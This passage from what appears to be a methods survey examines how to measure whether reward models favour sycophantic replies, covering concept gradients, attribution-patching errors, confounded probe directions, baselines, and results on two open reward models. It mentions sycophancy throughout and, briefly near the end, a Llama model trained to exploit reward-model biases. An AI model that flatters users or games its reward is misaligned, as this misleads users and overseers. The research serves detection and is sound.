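Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, replace the fixed direction with a function g(h) that estimates how strongly an activation shows the property. This function can be a neural network. Its gradient ∇g points in the direction in which the property increases fastest from the current activation, so the direction can differ from one response to the next. The concept gradient is

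$$CG = \frac{\nabla g \cdot \nabla r}{\|\nabla g\|^2}$$

A small step of ε∇g changes the property by ε‖∇g‖² and the score by ε(∇g · ∇r). The concept gradient is the second change divided by the first, which is the change in score per unit of the property. In the example, ∇g = (y, x) and ∇r = 3(y, x), so the concept gradient is 3 for all four kinds of reply, which is correct.

If g is linear, the concept gradient and S have the same sign and differ only in scale, but that difference can matter. Bai and colleagues give an example in which one concept has a tenth of another's influence, but TCAV ranks it ten times higher because the layer stores it on a compressed scale. Multiplying S by the gap also corrects this error.

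In a synthetic test, Bai and colleagues made the concepts sine functions of the inputs and trained a network to output a weighted sum of them, so the true influence of each concept was known. The mean squared error of the estimated influence was 0.0036 for the concept gradient and 0.035 for TCAV at its best layer. They also tested both methods on classifiers of 200 bird species. With one classifier, the 30 concepts that the concept gradient ranked highest included 98% of the attributes a bird had, compared with 73% for TCAV. The bird result is weaker evidence, because a method can score well by finding attributes that are present even if the classifier doesn't use them.

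The concept gradient requires training g, which Bai and colleagues do by fine-tuning a copy of the model under test. If the copy predicts the property from different information than the original model uses, the two gradients are no longer comparable. Bai and colleagues limit this risk by using the latest layer at which the copy still predicts the property with close to its best accuracy.

The concept gradient also assumes that the property changes by the shortest move in activation space. Many moves raise g by the same amount, and real edits to a text may not follow the shortest one. In the earlier example with the reward head (−1, 2), if g is the logistic regression probe, the concept gradient predicts that sycophancy lowers the score by 0.85, just as S did, although the average score rises by 1. A more flexible g doesn't necessarily correct this.

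As a gradient, it also describes only small steps. A straight line from (1, 1) against ∇g passes through (0, 0) and reaches (−1, −1), which is again agreement.

Before training a nonlinear g, a researcher can check whether one is needed. If the property is a straight direction, the differences between the two activations within each counterfactual pair should be nearly parallel across pairs. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* describes a similar check on images, using a singular value decomposition to find the one direction that best reconstructs all the differences. The reported accuracy of this reconstruction was only 24% to 44% for clothing textures, depending on the layer, but reached 84% for image contrast.

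### Errors measured in language models

Evidence on how far gradients mislead in real networks comes mainly from activation patching, in which a researcher replaces part of a model's activations on one text with the same part from another text and records the change in the output. Each part needs a separate run. Attribution patching estimates all these changes from a single gradient by multiplying it by the difference between the two texts' activations. Multiplying S by the gap gives the same kind of estimate for a step along v whose length equals the gap.

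Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two methods on language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They found two kinds of false negative, in which a part of the model has a large true effect but a small estimated one. One kind came from saturated attention. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, corrected many of these errors with less compute than two extra runs.

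A gradient can also be wrong because of cancellation, when part of a network raises the output directly but lowers it through later layers. If the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, the total is 0.2, but a gradient that overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives 0.02. Kramár and colleagues reduce this error by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the results, which adds about one backward pass per layer. This helps less when there are many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to particular texts.

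The approximation missed only a small minority of the important parts. A few misses do little harm when a researcher is searching thousands of neurons, but when a test covers only one sycophancy direction, a single false negative makes the whole result wrong. Kramár and colleagues also mention a conjecture by their co-author Neel Nanda that the approximation may be worse for whole layers than for single neurons, since larger changes are more likely to have nonlinear effects. The directional sensitivity test uses whole-layer activations, although it moves them along only one direction.

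Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the gradient's errors for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the average error was about 20% on two tasks and 53% on recalling facts. The gradient understated the effect of one attention head by a factor of 4.4, and the head ranked 27th by the gradient but 7th by its true effect.

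Zhang and Wang also found that most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the change, not from the component itself. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A researcher therefore can't tell whether S is reliable by checking whether one layer looks linear.

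Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that such errors often do not average out over many examples. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and the error for a given component tended to have the same sign on every prompt. Averaging over more examples then reduces random variation in the estimate but does not remove this bias.

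None of these studies tested probe directions in a reward model. They also measured the gradient's error by comparing it with patching one component at a time. Both methods miss effects that appear only when two components change together, so the measured errors don't include those caused by redundancy.

### Finite steps

The simplest remedy is to take the step and record the new score:

$$\Delta r = r(h + \alpha v) - r(h)$$

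Here α is the step length, and one gap is a natural choice for it. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* calls this method Robust Concept Activation Vectors and applies it to image classifiers. The method corrects for saturation and curvature in the layers after h, but not for curvature in how h itself represents the property.

One experiment in that paper used microscope images of lymph nodes. The researchers raised the contrast of the cancerous images before training, which made contrast a useful cue for the classifier. They then changed each test image's contrast by 3% and measured how much the prediction changed. Finite steps ranked the images by sensitivity in nearly the right order (rank correlation 0.85), while TCAV's ranking was no better than chance (−0.09).

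Finite steps worked well in the paper's experiment, but the results cast doubt on its explanation that TCAV failed because of its linear approximation. As the step grew from 0.1 to 10, the average effect grew in exact proportion, from 0.00002 to 0.002, as a linear approximation would predict. The TCAV baseline also used the cosine between the gradient and v, which discards the gradient's length and with it much of the difference between sensitive and insensitive images.

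For a single direction, a finite step also takes less compute than a gradient, since it needs one extra forward pass and no backward pass. Gradients are faster for many directions, because each response's gradient gives S for every direction. Testing 500 random directions on 1,000 responses takes 500,000 forward passes with finite steps, but only 1,000 backward passes with gradients. A sensible compromise is to use gradients to survey layers and directions, and finite steps to test the sycophancy direction and a smaller set of random ones.

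A few finite steps can also correct an average based on gradients. Zhang and colleagues measured some effects exactly, calculated the average error of the gradient estimates, and added it to the estimates for new prompts. On factual recall, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79%. On one other combination of task and model, it increased the error by 52%. They attribute this increase to biased selection of the measurements. In a related experiment, correcting estimates using only the components with the largest estimated effects made the results worse in eight of nine settings. To adapt the method to a reward model, a researcher should therefore choose the responses for exact measurement at random, not by the size of S.

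### Averaging along a path

Another remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the start and the end of the step. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes this as a repair for attribution patching where the function is locally flat. The method is called integrated gradients, and for a step δ it computes

$$\int_0^1 \nabla r(h + t\delta) \cdot \delta \; dt = r(h + \delta) - r(h)$$

In the saturation example, suppose a researcher divides the path from a = 0 to a = 3 into five equal intervals and averages the slopes at their midpoints. Multiplying that average by 3 gives 3.98, which matches the true change to two decimal places.

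The equation also shows that the method is unnecessary for a single direction, because the exact average equals the result of one finite step, which only requires running the model at the two ends. The method is useful for dividing a change among many parts. For example, if the path runs from the activation of a candid reply to that of its sycophantic counterpart, the average gradient splits the difference between their scores into a part along v and a remainder, which a finite step along v alone can't do.

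Zhang and Wang estimate that using ten points for every attention head would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models of 8 billion parameters or more. It would take this long because each head is treated separately. For one direction, ten points need only ten backward passes per response.

### Second derivatives

A third option is to measure how the slope itself changes:

$$r(h + \delta) - r(h) \approx \nabla r \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{T} H \delta$$

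H is the matrix of second derivatives. The calculation needs only the product of H and δ, not the whole matrix, and this takes one more backward pass. For r = a − a², the correction changes the prediction from +2 to −2, which is the true value. For the saturated reply at a = 3, it raises the predicted fall only from 0.12 to 0.47, while the true fall is 3.98. The curve is so flat there that its second derivative gives little information about the steep part.

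The correction usually helps. In Zhang and Wang's experiments, it reduced the error from 20% to 8% on one Llama task. But on a task with a smaller model, Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22% to 47% because the step was too large for the approximation. Dividing that step into five and correcting each part separately brought the error down to 18%.

Second derivatives are perhaps more useful as a warning that an estimate may be wrong. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate and flag ratios above 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this flagged 40% of components, which included 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. The saturated reply has a ratio of 3, so the check would flag it. The candid reply at a = 0 would pass because its second derivative is zero, even though its estimate of 12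 is three times too high.

### Steps outside the normal range

A large step can produce an activation that no real text would produce. The network still computes a score from that activation, but the score may depend on parts of the network that real replies never use.

Grant and colleagues show how this happens in a small network whose score is the sum of the outputs of three ReLU units. One natural example of class B has the activation (0, 0, 1, 0). At that activation all three units are off, so the score and its gradient are both zero. Adding the difference between the means of classes A and B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the score rises to 0.5. But the whole increase comes from the third unit, which is off for every natural example of either class.

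Averaging hides the problem in this example. The natural A examples score 0.25 and 0.5, and the shifted B examples score 0.5 and 0.25, so both pairs average 0.375. A researcher who checked only whether the step reproduced the average difference between the classes would find perfect agreement, even though half of the examples reached their scores by a route the network doesn't normally use.

Even a step of one gap can take an activation outside the normal range. The step moves a candid reply to the typical position of a sycophantic one along v but leaves all other coordinates unchanged, and that combination may never occur naturally. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with activations that fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They also found that three common interventions,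 including adding a difference of means, moved activations in real models measurably away from their natural distribution.

Moving an activation outside the normal range is harmless if the change has no effect on later layers. To find suspicious cases, Nadaf's reward-lens library computes each patched activation's Mahalanobis distance from a sample of normal activations and flags values above 2. The Mahalanobis distance is measured from the sample mean, relative to the natural spread in each direction. In high dimensions, that threshold can flag ordinary activations, because one with 4,096 coordinates typically lies about 64 units from the mean. It is safer to set the threshold from the distances of normal activations that were not used to fit the distribution.

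A researcher can also move the shifted activation back to the nearest point within the normal range. In the small network, this removes the false effect. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead moves activations along the curved surface on which normal activations lie. If they lie on a circle of radius 1, the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 from the centre, while a path along the arc stays on the circle. This requires first estimating the surface from data.

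Small steps are safer in this respect but can miss saturation and curvature, so no single step size is best. If the effect appears only after a step of several gaps, it may not occur on real text, so the researcher should look for it in the scores of real replies.

### Failures and checks

| Failure | Result of the test | What is true | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation: r = 4 × tanh(a) at a = 3 | S = 0.04 | Removing the property lowers the score by 3.98 | A finite step to a = 0, or S on the candid reply |
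| Curvature: r = a − a² at a = 0 | S = 1 | A step of 2 lowers the score by 2 | Finite steps of several sizes, or the second derivative |
| Interaction: r = c × a | Average S = 0, sign fraction 0.5 | Agreement raises the score for users who are right and lowers it for users who are wrong | Separate results for each context |
| Redundancy: r = 2 × min(1, p + q) at p = q = 1 | S = 0 for each feature and for both | Removing both lowers the score by 2 | A finite step on both features together |
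| Cancellation: direct effect 2.0, indirect effect −1.8 | Estimated effect of 0.02 | The effect is 0.2 | A finite step, or blocking the gradient through one layer at a time |
| Curved property: agreement = x × y | No usable direction | The score depends only on agreement | The concept gradient, or a later layer |
| Finite step outside the normal range | The score rises by 0.5 | The rise comes from a unit that is off for all natural examples | Comparison with normal activations, or the scores of real replies |

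## Checking the direction and testing on models with a known answer

S can be computed for any direction, so a correctly computed value may have nothing to do with sycophancy. The researcher has to check that v represents sycophancy and that the effect along v is larger than the effects along comparable directions. The strongest check is to run the whole test on a model whose dependence on the property is already known.

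### A confounded direction

Suppose a reward model's final activation has two coordinates, agreement with the user and correctness. Each is 1 if the reply has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The reward head has a weight of −0.2 on agreement and +1.0 on correctness, so agreement slightly lowers the score.

The researcher collects questions with two possible answers, and seven out of eight users in the data happen to be right. Agreeing replies are then correct 87.5% of the time, and disagreeing replies 12.5% of the time. The group means differ by 1 in agreement and 0.75 in correctness. Scaling (1, 0.75) to length 1 gives v = (0.8, 0.6), and

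$$S = 0.8 \times (-0.2) + 0.6 \times 1.0 = +0.44$$

The sign is wrong, because v is partly a correctness direction. The size of the error depends on how many users are right:

| Users who are right | v | S | S × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | (0.71, −0.71) | −0.85 | −1.20 |
| 50% | (1, 0) | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 60% | (0.98, 0.20) | 0 | 0 |
| 87.5% | (0.80, 0.60) | +0.44 | +0.55 |
| 100% | (0.71, 0.71) | +0.57 | +0.80 |

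The true effect of agreement is −0.2 in every row. The measured sign is most likely to be wrong when the effect is small. If the weight on agreement were −0.05, the sign would flip once more than 52.5% of users were right. A dataset in which every user is wrong makes the effect look six times as large as it is here, even though such a dataset is a natural choice for studying sycophancy.

The usual diagnostics don't reveal the problem. In this example, a probe separates the two groups perfectly, and refitting v on new data of the same kind gives the same direction.

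Fel and colleagues built their sycophancy direction from conversations in which a language model answered correctly and the user then objected. They counted the model as giving in if its second answer was wrong and as holding firm if it was still right, so giving in always coincided with being wrong, as in the top row of the table. This suited their goal of stopping a language model from abandoning correct answers. But in a reward model, a direction built this way would mix the effect of agreement with the effect of correctness.

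### Checks on what the direction represents

Matched pairs remove many confounds. In an experiment on bird classifiers, Fel and colleagues placed each of 64 birds on both a land and a water background. The bird's species, pose and size are the same within each pair, so they cancel out of the mean difference.

Text is harder to match because usually only one of two opposing replies to a factual question can be correct, so the test needs equal numbers of users who are right and users who are wrong.

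If the data are already collected and unbalanced, the researcher can fit the activations to both labels at once:

$$h = c + a \times \text{agreement} + b \times \text{correctness} + \text{noise}$$

Here a, b and c are vectors, and a is the agreement direction with correctness held fixed. In the example, a is (1, 0) for any mixture of right and wrong users. But if every user is wrong, the agreement and correctness labels are exact opposites, and no calculation can separate them.

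Comparing the projections h · v for different kinds of reply shows whether a confound remains. With v = (0.8, 0.6), an agreeing reply projects 1.4 further than a disagreeing one if the user is right, but only 0.2 further if the user is wrong. A pure agreement direction would give a difference of 1 in both cases. The same check works for politeness, flattery, apology and length. For example, polite but candid replies should project about as far as blunt candid ones.

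A direction also represents the absence of whatever the comparison group contains. Nicolson and colleagues trained image classifiers on coloured shapes and found that the vector for red often had a negative cosine with the vectors for blue and green, so it also represented "not blue" and "not green". If candid replies contain more explanation than sycophantic ones, a sycophancy direction will partly represent "less explanation", and S may be negative for that reason alone.

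Two directions can also be similar because they share a comparison group. In the skin cancer task, Nicolson and colleagues fitted vectors for regular and irregular blood vessel patterns against images that experts had labelled as having neither. The two vectors were more similar than most other pairs despite their opposite meanings, but this was no longer true when the comparison images were random. Similar directions for regressive and progressive sycophancy would therefore be weak evidence of a shared mechanism if both were fitted against the same candid replies.

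Testing v on topics that were not used to fit it helps detect whether it reflects subject matter. Fel and colleagues tested their direction on new questions, with replies built from templates such as "I stand corrected" and "I stand by my answer". The AUROC was 0.981, meaning that a random reply that gave in had a 98.1% chance of projecting further along the direction than a random reply that held firm. This is good evidence that the direction doesn't depend on particular questions. But the reply that gives in is always wrong in the new pairs too, so a high AUROC doesn't show whether the direction tracks agreement or error. Held-out data can test for a suspected confound only if they break the association, in this case by including pairs in which the reply that gives in is correct.

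On unbalanced data, the mean difference includes every property that differs on average between the groups, while a classifier may ignore a confound that doesn't help it separate them. Balancing the data corrects the mean difference, but a classifier's weights can still give S the wrong sign even on clean pairs, as in the earlier example with the reward head (−1, 2). The mean difference is therefore the better choice for S once the pairs are well matched.

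### How much directions vary

The same examples can give opposite results at different layers. Nicolson and colleagues measured the TCAV score for "cross" in a classifier of coloured shapes. The score indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. Probes classified shapes with more than 93% accuracy at every layer tested, so a failure to encode the concept doesn't explain the contradiction.

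To see how common this was, they gave each pair of concept and class a consistency score, which is 1 if all layers fall on the same side of the baseline and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for the coloured shapes and 0.87 for a network trained on ordinary photographs. Most layers therefore agreed, but at least a quarter of them contradicted the others in 23% of cases for the shapes and 14% for the photographs. A researcher who tests only one layer cannot tell whether the result is one of these cases.

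Fel and colleagues compared three sycophancy vectors in a language model. At every layer, they collected the tokens that activated each vector most strongly. Another language model then described these tokens without being told which vector they came from. The descriptions were mostly about formatting, boilerplate and the boundaries of the text. Only one vector's descriptions mentioned stance or agreement, and only in its first eight layers, where the vector responded to the opening words of its own training replies. On replies that a language model judge had labelled sycophantic, the three vectors' activation patterns looked much like those of random vectors.

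The vectors could still be meaningful despite this worrying result. Fel and colleagues report that their vector was better for steering than the earlier one they compared it with. Tokens are ranked by their projection onto the direction, and a boundary token with an unusually large activation can have a large projection on almost any direction. Sycophantic and candid replies may still differ reliably in their projections, but by a smaller amount. The list of top tokens is therefore a poor way to validate a direction for measuring S, although it is a good reason not to use the direction to search a dataset for sycophantic examples.

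Sycophancy may also take several forms. *Gotta Catch them all* proposes three modes: agreeing out of warmth, flattering to win approval, and giving way to avoid conflict. The researchers wrote 948 situations involving social pressure and ran each through the language model Gemma 2 with a system prompt for each mode and a neutral one. For each situation, they subtracted the activation under the neutral prompt from the activation under each mode's prompt, which left only the change caused by the mode.

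From layer 14 onward, linear probes told the modes apart perfectly, while a language model judge that read only the replies classified them with 57.8% accuracy. However, each mode had its own system prompt, so the probes could simply have detected the prompt. When the researchers replaced the system prompts with situations designed to induce each mode, newly trained probes reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. This is stronger evidence, though the text of the situations also differs between modes. Probes transferred between the two set-ups reached only 81.7% accuracy, and only after the researchers removed a constant offset. The directions therefore depend partly on how the experiment induces the behaviour.

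The three modes also shared a dominant direction and differed mainly in directions along which the activations vary less. Adding the top eight directions for approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour, compared with only 40% for conflict avoidance. A direction fitted to a mixture of sycophantic replies will probably mostly capture what they share. If a reward model scores flattery highly but penalises timid agreement, a single S could hide both effects. Nobody has established that reward models contain the same three modes, so it is safest to fit a separate direction for each type of reply and compare the results before combining them.

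### Probe accuracy on reward models

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested what reward models encode. Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but not sycophancy. For each property, they froze the reward model, trained a linear classifier on its final activations for roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses, and measured the classifier's accuracy on about 1,000 others.

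On the easier version of the benchmark, a reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged 79.6% accuracy, compared with 75.2% for the Llama baseline. The paper is unclear about whether the baselines had any preference training. If the Llama baseline had none, most of the accuracy came from the original language model, and preference training added 4.4 percentage points. Either way, the result is about what information the activations contain, not how the reward head uses it.

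High accuracy can also come from unbalanced labels. Five reward models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. Probably about 90.9% of the test responses had the same label, and the classifiers gave that label to nearly everything. The baseline's 89.1% would then be worse than giving every response the more common label. A test of a sycophancy probe should use equal numbers of sycophantic and candid replies, or at least report the share of the more common label next to the accuracy.

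Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on different amounts of preference data and used each to train a policy. Reward models with higher probe accuracy produced better policies, with a correlation above 0.8 for every property. This makes the benchmark useful for choosing a reward model. But more preference data could improve both the activations and the reward head, so the correlation doesn't show that the score depends on a given property.

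Huo and colleagues tried to find out which properties a reward model relies on for a particular response. They grouped labelled activations into clusters and measured the distance from the response's activation to the centre of each cluster. They interpreted a shorter distance to the harmlessness clusters as greater reliance on harmlessness. This inference is weak because the distances don't depend on the reward head, so they would stay the same even if the head's weights for harmlessness were set to zero.

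The distances were useful for filtering training data. When Huo and colleagues left out samples that were far from every cluster, the policy's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they left out the same number at random. The improvement suggests that scores are less reliable for unusual responses, but it is not evidence about which property produced a score.

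### The repeated-training test

Any two groups of texts give a direction, even if the groups are random. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues refitted each concept vector, typically 500 times, with a different random comparison set each time. They used a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5, and halved the significance threshold to allow for two hypotheses. In one network, the test removed a spurious result that "dotted" was important for recognising zebras.

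The test measures only whether the result is stable, so even a tiny effect can be significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error over 500 runs is 0.0045. An average score of 0.52 then gives t = 4.5, which is highly significant, even though S is positive for barely more than half the examples. The researcher also chooses the number of runs, and can make almost any deviation significant by adding more.

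The test is even worse at a linear reward head, where every sign fraction is exactly 0 or 1, so any direction stable enough to stay on one side of zero will pass. Nicolson and colleagues left out such layers for this reason. The confounded direction (0.8, 0.6) would also pass, because refitting it with the same mixture of users gives a positive S every time.

Nicolson and colleagues used a measured baseline instead of the fixed value of 0.5. They fitted vectors between pairs of random image sets and tested whether the concept's average score differed from the average for these vectors, using 30 vectors per concept and a threshold of 0.01. The random average was often very close to 0.5, but measuring it avoids that assumption.

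With counterfactual pairs, there is no random comparison set to vary. The researcher can instead resample the pairs with replacement, refit v, resample the test replies in the same way, and recompute S times the gap. Repeating this 1,000 times and taking the middle 95% of the results gives an interval in units of reward, which is more informative than a p-value. All the replies to one question should stay together in each sample, since they aren't independent.

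Testing many properties and layers requires a stricter threshold. For six properties at eight layers, the researcher can divide the threshold by 48, the number of tests, although this is stricter than necessary when neighbouring layers give similar results.

### Random directions, shuffled labels and unrelated properties

Random directions are the easiest baseline to compute but a weak one. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed vector averages zero and has a standard deviation of

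$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}} \approx 0.016$$

for activations of 4,096 numbers. About 95% of random directions therefore have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031 with the reward head. A sycophancy direction with a cosine of 0.05 would be more than three standard deviations from zero, and only about one random direction in 700 would do as well. But if the reward head has length 2 and the gap is 0.5, the predicted effect is 0.05, enough to move an even comparison to 51.2%.

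A direction for almost any real property can easily beat random directions, because real texts differ mostly along a limited number of directions and a random direction is nearly perpendicular to all of them. Directions for length, topic or formality could all have cosines well above 0.05.

Whether a cosine looks small or large can depend on the baseline. Fel and colleagues compared their sycophancy direction with the average difference between chosen and rejected replies, and described the two as largely disentangled because the cosine stayed below 0.097. A cosine of 0.097 is small as a share of the whole difference between the replies, but in 4,096 dimensions it would be six standard deviations from the average for random directions.

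Shuffling the labels gives a more realistic baseline. For each counterfactual pair, the researcher tosses a coin to decide which reply to call sycophantic, then refits v and repeats the test. The shuffled directions are built from the same activations as the real one, so they reflect the same topics and patterns of variation. If the scores within a pair typically differ by 2, the shuffled effects at a linear head have a standard deviation of about 0.1 with 400 pairs. A measured effect of 0.3 would be clearly larger than expected by chance.

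This comparison must use S times the gap, because S alone can be large even when the direction is only noise. Shuffling makes the average difference between the groups very short, but dividing it by its length to get v scales it up again.

Comparing results with those from shuffled labels still can't detect confounding. In the earlier example, correctness is associated with the sycophancy label, and shuffling destroys that association too. The wrong answer of +0.55 would therefore stand out clearly from the shuffled results.

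The most demanding baseline is a set of directions for other real properties, such as British spelling, the use of bullet points or the presence of a greeting. The researcher fits each one with the same method and number of pairs. If sycophancy has a smaller effect than British spelling, describing the model as rewarding sycophancy would be misleading, even if the effect is statistically significant. Nadaf's six directions in one open reward model allow this kind of comparison, though a reward model might reasonably be expected to use several of those properties.

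The drawback is that each property needs its own dataset. With 20 unrelated properties, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 21, or about 4.8%, reached when the tested property has a larger effect than all 20. Some of the unrelated properties may also affect the score for good reasons. The researcher should check this by scoring the edited texts directly, and test likely confounds such as length separately.

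### Image classifiers with a known answer

These checks can rule out particular errors, but they can't show how often the test is right. To measure that, the researcher needs models whose dependence on a property is known from other evidence.

Kim and colleagues ran such an experiment with pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They wrote a caption on each picture so that a classifier could learn to recognise the object, read the word, or do both. They trained four networks, each on captions with a different level of noise. At 0% noise the caption always named the object, and at 30% noise a random word replaced the correct caption on 30% of pictures. A network gains less from reading the captions when they are noisier.

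To find out what each network had learned, the researchers tested it on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had used the image. They then fitted one vector to the images and another to the captions, with the other pixels shuffled, and compared the TCAV scores.

Judging by their accuracy without captions, all four networks relied more on the image than on the caption for cabs, and TCAV gave the image a high score in each. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, and so did the TCAV score for the image. By contrast, when 50 people looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, they identified the more important feature 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

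This is direct evidence that the sign fraction can follow a real change in what a network uses, but it comes from four small-scale cases compared mostly by eye. The known answer was also only approximate, because accuracy without captions measures whether the image is sufficient, while TCAV measures how the output responds to a small change when both cues may be present. A network that could use either cue equally well would keep its accuracy without captions, even if it relied heavily on them when they were present.

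Nicolson and colleagues found a case in which TCAV probably gave the wrong answer. They trained a classifier on coloured shapes in which only triangles could be red, though triangles could be other colours too. One class was "striped triangles", so the correct rule involves stripes and triangles but not colour. TCAV also gave red a high score. It did not give red a high score in an otherwise identical dataset where every colour was equally common for every shape.

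The classifier recognised all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it didn't need red to identify them. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use red and that the red vector had absorbed part of the triangle vector. Perfect accuracy doesn't rule out a small contribution from colour, but their explanation is convincing because the cosines between the vectors showed the same mixing. This is the same error as in the agreement and correctness example, but in a trained network. The association was in the classifier's own training data, so carefully balancing the examples used to fit v may not prevent the error.

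### Planting a preference in a reward model

The equivalent experiment for sycophancy would train several reward models on the same pairs of replies and vary only the labels. Take questions of taste, where neither reply is incorrect, and label the agreeing reply as preferred in a fixed share q of the pairs. A model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula that fits these labels exactly will give the agreeing reply a lead of

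$$r(\text{agree}) - r(\text{disagree}) = \ln\frac{q}{1 - q}$$

That is 0 for a rate of 50%, 0.41 for 60%, 1.10 for 75% and 2.20 for 90%. The experiment would provide a known size as well as a known order, which the caption experiment could not. At each layer, S times the gap should come close to these numbers. The model trained at 50% is especially useful because it may encode agreement without using it, so any large effect in that model is a false positive.

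For factual questions, the labeling rule needs to include correctness. To plant an effect of 0.4 for agreement and 1.6 for correctness, the researcher would label the agreeing reply as preferred in 23% of pairs where the user is wrong and 88% of pairs where the user is right. A sound test should recover 0.4 for agreement in both groups. The researcher would then fit v to deliberately unbalanced data to measure how much confounding the test can tolerate.

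The researcher should measure the actual lead on new pairs and use that as the known answer, because a reward model might learn a planted preference only in part, or not at all. Kim and colleagues' networks, for example, relied mainly on the image to recognise cabs even when every caption was correct. Several training runs at each rate would show how much the result varies by chance.

No published study appears to have tested directional sensitivity on reward models in this way. Sharma and colleagues compared an ordinary preference model with a non-sycophantic version, so it is known which of the two should favour sycophancy more, but they used the models to select responses and did not measure derivatives. Researchers have also planted a related behaviour in a policy by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic documents about the biases of reward models and then training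 it to exploit those biases. This provides a known answer about the policy's behaviour, which can't be used to calibrate a measurement of a reward model's score.

Even if the test succeeds on models with a planted preference, it may not work on ordinary reward models. A preference planted with a consistent rule may be simpler than one learned from thousands of annotators, and may lie closer to a single direction. A failure on the planted models would be more informative than a success, because a method that can't recover a simple preference is unlikely to measure a complicated one.

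## Directions measured in two open reward models

Nadaf's reward-lens, a software library with a paper reporting its first results, is the published work closest to the directional sensitivity test on finished reward models. Nadaf measured directions for six properties in two open 8-billion-parameter models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 ("Skywork") and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 ("ArmoRM"). Of the six properties, agreement had the strongest link to Skywork's score. But when Nadaf scored pairs of texts directly, Skywork gave the sycophantic ones lower scores, so it isn't clear whether the model favours agreement.

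### Cosine and slope

For each property, Nadaf took pairs of example replies, one with the property and one without, and computed the direction v as the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token. The first measure is the cosine between v and the reward head w. For a linear head, the cosine is 0 if moving along v doesn't change the score.

The second measure comes from steering. Nadaf added αv to the last token's activation for six values of α between −2 and 2, recorded the change in score each time, and fitted a straight line whose slope is the change in score per unit of α. This method uses finite steps instead of gradients, but the slope equals S if the points lie on a straight line.

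| Property | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | Slope ÷ cosine | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope | Slope ÷ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | +0.0034 | 0.046 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.062 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | +0.0079 | 0.099 |
| Formality | 0.287 | +0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | +0.0040 | 0.085 |
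| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | +0.0063 | 0.102 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | +0.0063 | 0.079 |

The agreement slope is about 300 times larger in Skywork than in ArmoRM, mostly because the two models score on different scales. On helpfulness pairs, the scores of the preferred and rejected replies typically differ by 6.4 in Skywork and 0.08 in ArmoRM. Moving one unit along the agreement direction changes the score by 16% of that typical difference in Skywork and 4% in ArmoRM. For the helpfulness direction, the figures are 13% and 10%. This comparison is still rough, because a step of length 1 may be large for one model's activations and small for the other's.

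The results also leave out the gap between the two groups of examples, although the library computes it. Without the gap, readers can't tell how much agreement affects Skywork's scores. A slope of 1.0 predicts a 62% preference for the agreeing reply if the gap is 0.5, and 99% if it is 5.

### Why the two measures match

In Skywork, the slope divided by the cosine is between 2.82 and 2.95 for all six properties. We should expect a nearly constant ratio if Nadaf took both measurements at the last layer, the library's default, because only the final normalisation and the reward head come after it. The slope is then approximately w · v divided by the scale of the activation, which equals the cosine times a number that doesn't depend on the property. The remaining differences of a few per cent are small enough to come from the normalisation.

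So the slope is hardly an independent check on the cosine, because if v is a poor agreement direction, both numbers are wrong in the same way.

Nadaf also regards the straightness of Skywork's steering curves as strong evidence that the model represents agreement as a linear direction. But steering at the last layer gives a nearly straight line for almost any direction, including a random one. A straight line from steering at a middle layer would be better evidence of a linear representation.

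### Confidence and hedging

Confidence and hedging are close to opposites. If the two directions represented only those properties, v for hedging would point roughly opposite to v for confidence, and their cosines with w would have opposite signs. In Skywork, both cosines are positive, at 0.261 and 0.245.

The simplest explanation is that both directions share a component, other than confidence, that raises the reward. Suppose each direction is the sum of this shared component and a specific one, and that the two specific components are exact opposites. The shared component then contributes the average of the two cosines, 0.253, and the specific component contributes half their difference, 0.008. On these assumptions, confidence itself has almost no effect on Skywork's score.

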